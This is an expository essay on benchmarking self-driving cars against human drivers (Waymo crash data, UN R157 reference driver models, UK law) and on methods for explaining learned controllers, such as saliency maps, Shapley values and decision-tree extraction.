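Accounting for fault would make Waymo look better still, because the headline rates include crashes that the other driver caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes (16%). In a crash between two human drivers, one is usually the main contributor, so the average driver's share should be around half.

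The injury figures make Waymo's driving look safer than it is, because its cars sometimes travel empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo answers that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also 82% rarer.

The comparison also gives the software credit for some human help. A Waymo car can request information from a remote worker when it encounters something unusual, so the crash rates reflect the cars and the remote staff together. A robotaxi operator can also suspend service in a storm or a flood, while human mileage includes trips by people who have to drive home anyway. Waymo does not correct for weather or time of day, because nobody has good figures for how far people drive in different weather or at different hours. Its cities get little snow, so its record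 does not show how the cars perform on icy roads.

None of these adjustments looks big enough to reverse the result for Waymo on city streets, but they make the exact percentage unreliable. They also provide no evidence about other companies.

### Which driver sets the bar?

Teoh and colleagues defend comparing Waymo with the average driver because that average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, reflects how people actually drive. But they add that doing better than this average does not make a fleet "safe." The average driver is a suitable comparison for the public health question of whether replacing today's drivers would mean fewer crashes. Waymo cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that introducing cars early, when they are slightly better than the average driver, prevents more harm than waiting for excellent ones. But a careful driver would be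 less safe after switching to a machine that only matches the average driver.

A sober, attentive driver is a stricter standard, but that driver's crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Dingus and colleagues (2016), who studied video of about 900 crashes, estimated that 36% of crashes would not happen without distraction. Reducing the human rate in the IIHS study by 36% gives a rough estimate of 2.6 crashes per million miles, still twice Waymo's rate. To match Waymo, a sober, attentive driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver.

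Attention alone may not achieve that. An earlier IIHS study of more than 5,000 crashes, reported by Carrier Management (2020), concluded that cars with perfect senses and no fatigue would prevent only about a third of them, because many of the rest come from choices such as driving too fast. Waymo has done better than this forecast, presumably in part because its cars also keep to the speed limit.

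An expert would be a still stricter standard. Comparing the machine with experts was practical for MYCIN and the racing drones, because a few specialists could perform the same task under the same conditions. For driving, nobody has crash statistics for a large enough group of experts, so regulators have mostly chosen a standard close to the attentive driver, and some have tried to define that driver with a formula.

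### A driver made of numbers

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. To decide which crashes those are, UNECE, the UN commission that issues the regulation, provides two reference drivers. The first behaves as follows when a car in the next lane cuts in.

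1. It notices the other car once that car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, close to the hardest stop a car can make on a dry road.

If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the car cutting in is doing 40, the gap shrinks by 5.6 meters every second. It shrinks by 6.4 meters before the reference driver starts to brake and by another 3.6 meters before the two cars' speeds match. If the gap is more than about 10 meters when the other car begins to drift, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it. If the gap is shorter, the system may crash and still meet the regulation, although UNECE expects some systems to do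 better.

The second reference driver looks further ahead. It calculates whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes gently at first, then harder as the danger grows.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that had filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

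The first model braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times. All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. People react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model always takes 1.15 seconds to react. The second model never crashed and typically braked 0.7 seconds before the volunteer. In five events it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

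The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since the volunteers had all avoided a crash and Olleja and colleagues had left out events involving distraction. However, only 3 of the 685 cut-ins in the original data were crashes, and two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, so they were probably not an especially careful group. A model that does worse than them is a poor stand-in for a careful driver. A reference model that reacts too slowly lets a dangerous system pass, while an overcautious one may cause a system to fail for a crash that no person could have avoided, because the model had already slowed down for a movement that a sensible driver would ignore.

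Waymo uses its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which has no fixed reaction time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response times come from data on real drivers who were watching the road, and that NIEON reacts faster when danger develops faster. Waymo can also make the standard stricter by shortening every response time by a fixed amount that it chooses, and it does so for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

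Waymo's researchers tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 such situations, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The researchers estimated that NIEON would have cut the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. Outperforming NIEON is a stronger result than outperforming the average driver, but the lead was only two crashes out of 16, in the company's own simulations.

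British law uses an attentive driver as the benchmark for automated vehicles but doesn't define that driver in numbers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." The government said in 2022 that it considers this a higher standard than the average driver. British courts already use a similar standard, under which driving is careless if it falls below that of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply it to one driver on one occasion by asking what a sensible person would have done, but an approval authority has to apply it to a vehicle before most of the situations the vehicle will face have arisen.

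The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles. In summer 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems is no more precise, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver.

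### What an average can hide

A self-driving fleet can injure fewer people overall than human drivers do and still make the roads more dangerous for one group. Suppose human drivers injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists over some distance, and the fleet injures 30 occupants and 15 cyclists over the same distance. Total injuries fall by 55%, but injuries to cyclists rise by 50%.

The IIHS study could not rule this out for real cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with them was 19% higher than the human rate, but that was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. The evidence is clearer now that Waymo's cars have driven more miles. Waymo counts 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where it estimates human drivers would have had 65, and 7 with pedestrians, where it estimates they would have had 93.

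Results for narrower groups of people remain uncertain, because crash data rarely separate them. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from published research and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. Waymo's cars do not use those detectors, but a company's cars could have the same weakness and still have a good overall record, since children are a small share of the people a car passes.

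The mix of crashes changes too. According to Waymo's figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

Human drivers rarely make some of the mistakes that automated cars make. In April 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have known that someone was under the car. The crash barely affected Cruise's average collision rate, but it helped end the company's driverless service.

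Other failures don't appear in crash statistics. In the school year that began in 2025, the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses that had stopped for children, including several after the company had tried to fix the software. Waymo issued a recall that December. CBT News mentions more recent recalls and federal scrutiny alongside the good IIHS result. Counts by American school bus drivers suggest that people illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year, so Waymo's cars may be no worse than average here. But a careful and competent driver doesn't do this, so the same behavior could meet a standard based on the average driver and fail the British one.

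GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026), a statement from the association of American state highway safety offices, argues that the standard should be "progress, not perfection." Its chief executive notes that human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads, and warns against overreacting to a single viral video. This is a fair objection to judging a fleet by its worst incident. But one incident can reveal more about a fleet than about a human driver, because every car runs the same software. If a flaw in that software makes one car misjudge a stopped bus, the other cars will repeat the mistake in similar situations, whereas one person's misjudgment shows only that one driver is bad.

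Shared software can also cause many failures at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests arrived together that the replies came late, cars stalled in intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo's crash rates include a stalled car only if something hits it, so they omit other harms, such as holding up a fire engine.

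## Should a machine have to explain itself better than a person?

After a crash, the police can ask a human driver what happened and why, but they can't question a neural network in the same way. This is a common reason for distrusting learned controllers. How much this difference matters depends on how good drivers' answers are and what people need them for.

### Do people know their own reasons?

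Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by working out a plausible reason from general beliefs about why people do things.

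*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that skeptics who cite this experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might be right that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position made it seem so. This defends the shopper's honesty, but an accident investigator given this kind of report would still not know the cause.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps at the time, and to at most 26% when counting those they said afterwards they had noticed.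 Their explanations of the swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as those of their real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) used the same trick with jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

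But people who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents objected at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out people being afraid to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people notice, using a computer version of the experiment and measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. With color photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps and later picked out 83% of the rest. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they let pass. With black-and-white faces, they later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, although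 their pupils had again widened.

Choice blindness is therefore probably weaker than the first experiments suggested, but that doesn't make human explanations much more reliable. Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew they had chosen the other one, but often went along with the swap because they assumed it was part of the experiment.

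People explain their choices much better when they have deliberately weighed several factors. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then report how much each feature had mattered to them. A computer model estimated the same weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was at least 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for movies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices described that person's weights less accurately than the person did, so people were not just guessing as an observer would.

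Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the features. Only 35% to 47% described their method correctly, though guessing would have given about 17%. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which gave them an advantage over most people.

None of these experiments involved drivers or pilots. A surgeon deciding whether to operate has time to weigh the considerations, like someone choosing a home, and may be able to report the main ones well. A driver who brakes within a second has no such time, so the driver's later explanation is more likely to be a reconstruction.

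### Why people seem easier to understand

Most people still feel that they understand a human's decisions better than an algorithm's. In three experiments with about 400 people each, reported in *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked participants to rate how well they understood how a human expert or an algorithm made decisions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of the participants first had to explain in detail how the decision was made.

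| Task | Decider | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video job interviews | recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the decision lowered people's confidence in every case, but much more when the decision-maker was a human expert. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume that another person does the same. Two further experiments support this. Telling people that a defendant's risk is easy to judge made them more overconfident that they understood the judge, but not the algorithm. Asking them to write about how they differed from a radiologist reduced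 their overconfidence about the radiologist, but again made no clear difference for the algorithm.

These ratings measure how well people think they understand a decision, so they don't show that people predict judges and algorithms equally badly. People may predict other drivers quite well by imagining themselves in their place, since most drivers want to avoid a crash and have similar eyes and reflexes. This works less well for a radiologist, whose skill most people lack.

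### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms often expect more of them than of people. They write about decisions such as bail and loans rather than physical control, but their argument applies to both.

1. Human decision makers are opaque, because the reasons they give often differ from the real causes.
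2. Algorithms can offer explanations about as good as human ones.
3. For human decisions, people accept such explanations as good enough.
4. The standard should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. So it is an unjustified double standard to demand more of algorithms just because they are opaque.

Zerilli and colleagues use "human explanation" to mean one given in terms of beliefs and goals, such as "I braked because I thought the child would run out." Nobody asks the driver to describe the neurons involved. They suggest that an algorithm can do something similar by listing the factors that counted most, or by stating what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a customer that driving less at night would have lowered their premium. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be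 justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

The experiments above support the first premise for quick or intuitive decisions, but much less for deliberate ones. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds that a human explanation can become true after it is given, because the person then acts in line with it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has made a kind of commitment, and colleagues will complain if she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day. In follow-up studies that Peters cites, people who had explained a swapped choice tended to pick the swapped-in face when they chose again later. When a separate program explains a network's decision, the explanation doesn't affect the network's next decision.

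This works best for decisions that people make slowly and colleagues can compare. A driver may sincerely promise to check the mirror and still forget. Peters also knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions, so his claim that human explanations are sometimes better is still a conjecture.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) challenge the second premise. They argue that some networks rely on combinations of inputs that match no everyday concept. An image classifier that depends on an odd product of pixel values, for example, has no "belief" about dogs that anyone could report. A simplified explanation in familiar terms might be wrong, and nobody could confirm that it was faithful. They are right that some networks may have no explanation in human terms, but too pessimistic about checking the explanations that do exist. If an explanation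 attributes a result to one input, an engineer can change that input and run the network again to see whether the result changes.

The third premise leaves out most of what makes people trust human decisions. Pilots have licenses, medical checks, simulator tests and a colleague in the next seat, and courts have appeals. Peters cites Maclure's similar point that institutions make up for the limits of individual reasoning. People accept a pilot's brief explanation because of this other evidence, so a machine that offered only an equally good explanation would give them less reason to trust it.

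Two objections concern the fourth premise. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that machines should meet a higher standard because people design them and can inspect the design. Their example is the first 737 MAX crash. Saying that MCAS "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would omit the important fact that the design relied on one sensor. Nobody can yet give an equivalent account of a pilot's brain or rewire it.

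MCAS was a rule-based controller, however, so while the example shows that investigators need design explanations of machines, it doesn't show that they can get useful ones for learned controllers. Engineers can completely describe a large network's layers and training data and still not know why it made an error at a particular junction.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that they should have to be more transparent. Human minds are opaque in ways that are stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly. In his main example, no human official would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some writers fear that a badly instructed AI might. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street is a more ordinary example,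 since nobody has to test whether human drivers know that they shouldn't drive off with someone under the car.

It is too generous to call human drivers "safe" when they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. But their failures are familiar, and societies have responded with breath tests, speed limits and rules on truckers' hours. Hill is right that a machine and a person can be equally opaque without being equally risky. His conclusion that machines must be more transparent is harder to accept, because people could also deal with unfamiliar failures through testing, monitoring or limits on use. His argument supports demanding more evidence, but explanations are only one kind of evidence.

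### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In a 2019 paper on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge diagnostic algorithms as it judges treatments, by whether careful studies show that they help. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. London concluded that insisting on an explanation at the expense of accuracy could harm patients.

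Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were known to precede sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

London's argument depends on evidence as good as a clinical trial's, and accuracy on old records is weaker evidence. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe models trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable model learned that asthma lowered the risk, which was true in the data because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used this prediction to send such patients home, some could have died. The researchers noticed the problem because they could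 read the rule. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others nobody had spotted.

A randomized trial might have revealed the danger too, but only by exposing patients to it. Trial results are also harder to rely on for learned controllers than for drugs, because a software update can change a controller and leave the old results in doubt, while a drug such as aspirin remains the same molecule. A controller may also encounter rare situations that never arose in the trial. London's argument is therefore strongest for a fixed system used under the conditions in which it was tested.

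### What is the explanation for?

People want explanations so they can contest a decision, assign blame, prevent a repeat or predict the next case. Human explanations serve some of these purposes better than others, and much of the disagreement over this question comes from treating them as a single purpose.

To contest a decision, a person needs a stated reason that can be checked and disputed. If a bank refuses a loan because of a missed payment, the customer can prove that the payment arrived. This works even if the loan officer had other motives, so an ordinary human answer is often enough. It is not enough when the complaint is about a hidden motive, such as racial bias, because a biased recruiter will give some other reason. An auditor can test an algorithm for such bias by changing the name on an application and running it again, but a recruiter would remember the first application.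 Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés to American employers and found that those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This revealed bias across employers but did not prove it in any single decision.

Blame depends partly on what someone knew and intended, so courts need human testimony even though it may be self-serving. A controller has no intentions to judge, so the relevant questions are who at the company approved the design, what the tests had shown, and whether anyone there ignored a warning. Emails and test reports may answer these questions, but an explanation of the network's calculations rarely will. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* warns that people who look for the individuals responsible for single errors can overlook harms to society as a whole.

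Preventing a repeat of an accident requires knowing its actual cause, which is where human explanations are weakest. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver told investigators that she had been looking at the car's display. But records from a video service showed that a television program had been streaming to her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the phone had distracted her.

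The car's log was more useful. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it ignored her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later ran revised software on the recorded sensor data and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. No one could run a similar test to find out how the safety driver would have reacted with her phone switched off.

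Finding the cause of a fault matters more when many cars share the same software. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 800 years, so correcting that driver would achieve almost nothing. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would encounter it ten times annually, and one successful repair would protect every car. A repair that misses the cause leaves the whole fleet exposed. For example, Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company tried to fix the software.

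A human explanation helps predict the next case largely because people already know a lot about one another. When a driver says "I didn't see him" about a pedestrian, that is useful because everyone knows roughly when people fail to see things. The same explanation from a self-driving car would reveal little about which other pedestrians it might miss. Engineers can make up for this by running the controller on thousands of variations of the scene, with different clothes, lighting and speeds, which is more than any human driver could be tested on.

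It is reasonable to ask machines for more than we ask of people, including complete logs and the ability to re-run decisions, because these take little effort to provide and have no human equivalent. Re-running a decision exactly requires every input, the same version of the software and any internal memory the controller had at the time. Testing what would have happened after a different action is harder. If a self-driving car had braked earlier, its cameras would have recorded different images from then on, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the scene, and the answer is only as accurate as the simulator.

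## How far can a learned controller be explained?

A full trace of a large network's arithmetic is faithful, but nobody can follow it, so researchers look for shorter explanations. Some methods score how much each input mattered, some approximate the policy with a model people can read, and others interpret the network's internal activity. Some newer controllers also produce written explanations of their actions. All of these explanations omit most of the calculation and can be wrong about the rest, so each kind needs its own check.

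### Which inputs mattered?

An attribution method scores each part of one input to a network by its influence on the output. For a camera image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the areas that supposedly mattered most. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a part of the input changed slightly.

Gradients can mislead even for a tiny network. When the water in the tank from earlier is well below its target, the valve stays fully open if the level rises or falls slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the low water is the only reason the valve is open.

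Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by comparing the output with and without each input. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit. For a controller with two inputs, A and B, the calculation is

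credit for A = ½ × (output knowing only A − output knowing neither) + ½ × (output knowing both − output knowing only B)

Suppose the tank's network receives the target and the level as separate inputs. Normally the target is 10, the level rests at 10.5, and the valve is half open. Someone raises the target to 11, and by the time the level reaches 11.4, the valve is 60% open. The network can't run with an input missing, so the method has to fill the gap with either the input's normal value or the value that best fits the other input. Since the level normally rests half a unit above the target, the second option would fill in a level of 11.5 for a target of 11, and a target of 10.9 for a level of 11.4.

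| | Filling gaps with normal values | Filling gaps with fitting values |
|---|---|---|
| Valve, knowing neither input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valve, knowing only the target | 1 | 0.5 |
| Valve, knowing only the level | 0 | 0.5 |
| Valve, knowing both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Credit for the target | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Credit for the level | −0.45 | +0.05 |

In both columns the credits add up to 0.1, the extra opening compared with normal. With normal values filled in, the higher target had a large effect that the higher level nearly canceled, while with fitting values neither input mattered much. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) notes that a policy is undefined when part of its input is missing, so someone must choose what to fill in. This choice matters a great deal for controllers because a good controller keeps its inputs closely related, so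 filling in normal values can create combinations that the plant never reaches.

Shapley values also depend on what they are meant to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the controller's action, the outcome that follows and the network's prediction of that outcome. In the tank, a sensor could strongly affect the valve without affecting whether the tank overflows. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), points out that Shapley values for a network's predicted reward do not explain how well the controller performs.

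The number of combinations of inputs doubles with each added input, so a controller with 20 sensors has about a million. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a second model to estimate the Shapley scores. This saves time, but the explanation then comes from another learned model that can also be wrong.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the original network had learned.

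Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps made from plain gradients, as it should. But maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without learning. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have accepted them, even though the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals.

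Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had made some methods look worse than they are. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network's map may reasonably highlight the digit. They therefore combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to one of two groups. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for networks without this training highlighted both pictures. This shows that the method does not ignore the network altogether, but Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

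A further problem with saliency maps for controllers is that people use them to explain behavior that unfolds over time. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 published claims based on saliency maps of game-playing networks, only three of which came with additional experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that networks learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel, but the highlighting faded or shifted when the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score made the network play worse, sometimes much worse, but hardly changed the map. The map correctly showed that the score mattered,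 but it did not indicate when play would get much worse. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, which researchers should then test by experiment.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

Another approach is to copy the network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with an algorithm called VIPER, which needs a trained network and an estimate of the total reward that would follow each possible action.

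1. Let the network control the plant, and record the states it reaches and the action it chooses in each.
2. Give each state a weight, equal to the estimated reward after the best action minus the estimated reward after the worst one.
3. Draw a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree control the plant, and record the states it reaches together with the action the network would have chosen in each. Add these to the earlier records and return to step 2.
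5. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The fourth step is needed because a tree, like any controller trained by imitation, can drift into states that its teacher never reached. The weights concentrate the tree's questions on the states where mistakes do the most harm. When the tank's level is near the target, the best action might have a value of 100 and the worst 99, so the weight is 1. Near the rim, where the worst action causes a flood, the values might be 100 and 20, so the weight is 80.

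Weighting matters because how often a copy agrees with the network is a poor measure of how well the copy performs. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a policy that makes the ideal choice at every step but one earns no reward, while another that almost never makes the ideal choice earns nearly the maximum. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to get a perfect score, while a similar method without weights needed 7,967.

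| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running, with a simulated two-legged body | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The three-node tree contains a single test, so anyone can apply it. The running tree scored only 4% lower than the network, but it has 9,757 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot work through such deep trees. Some of VIPER's trees are also larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Some networks cannot be approximated well by a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree that approximates its network poorly also performs poorly. Atari Pong was easier than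 it sounds because the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

If the decision tree controls the plant, its tests determine every action, but if the network stays in control, the tree only describes the network and may be wrong. Bastani and colleagues found such an error in simplified Pong. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could make the paddle swing back and forth and miss. The original network did not fail this way, so an engineer using the tree to understand the network would have looked for a fault the network didn't have.

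However, the tree was easy to repair when used as a replacement for the network. The researchers added one question at the top that led to a safer action, then proved by computer that the tree never lost. A tree is therefore most useful when the inputs are few and meaningful and it performs well enough to replace the network.

### Policies written as programs

A short program can express some policies more compactly than a tree. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma et al., 2018) used a trained network to guide a search for programs that could drive a simulated race car. The programs switched between PID formulas depending on conditions such as the car's distance from the middle of the track. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and performed better on unfamiliar tracks. But Bastani and colleagues report that networks beat such programs even at balancing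 a pole.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* presents a method that copies trained networks into compact programs that people can edit, and reports edits that corrected unwanted behavior in Atari games. It also notes that some other methods of this kind need people to design the program's building blocks, and several need a neural network to find the objects in an image first. A readable rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" explains little if the car's network failed to detect the pedestrian.

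### Looking inside the network

Researchers can look for recognizable concepts in the network's internal activity instead of copying the policy. They usually fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts a concept from that activity. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers then alter the activity and see whether the behavior changes to match.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed the network to plan, but the researchers could use probes to read from its activity where it would later push the boxes. When they altered the activity to represent a different route, the network tended to follow that route. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*,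 Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside robot-controlling models that related to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed how a robot arm moved in simulation and in a laboratory.

These are some of the best-supported explanations of learned policies, because the researchers tested them by intervening on the networks. But each covers only a few concepts the researchers already knew to look for. Even when a Sokoban network is found to contain a plan, something else in the network may sometimes override it.

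A controller's internal activity may also help warn of failure, even when nobody fully understands it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes recent failure detectors for robots. Some look for unusual internal activity, and others use internal activity to estimate how far the task has progressed.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Many newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and produces both text and a planned path. Before it gives a path, it may write something like "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk." This resembles the explanations people give one another and, like them, may not state the real reason for the action.

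In some designs, the system's written explanation cannot have caused the path it chose. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, explains that some compute the explanation and the path separately from the same image data, partly because writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

Even when a model's planned path can depend on its written reasoning, training may not make it do so. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without different inputs and written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, but leaving out the car's own motion and route made them much worse. A model with neither camera images nor reasoning planned about as well as one with everything. The planning step inside the models also gave more weight to the motion and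 route data than to the reasoning.

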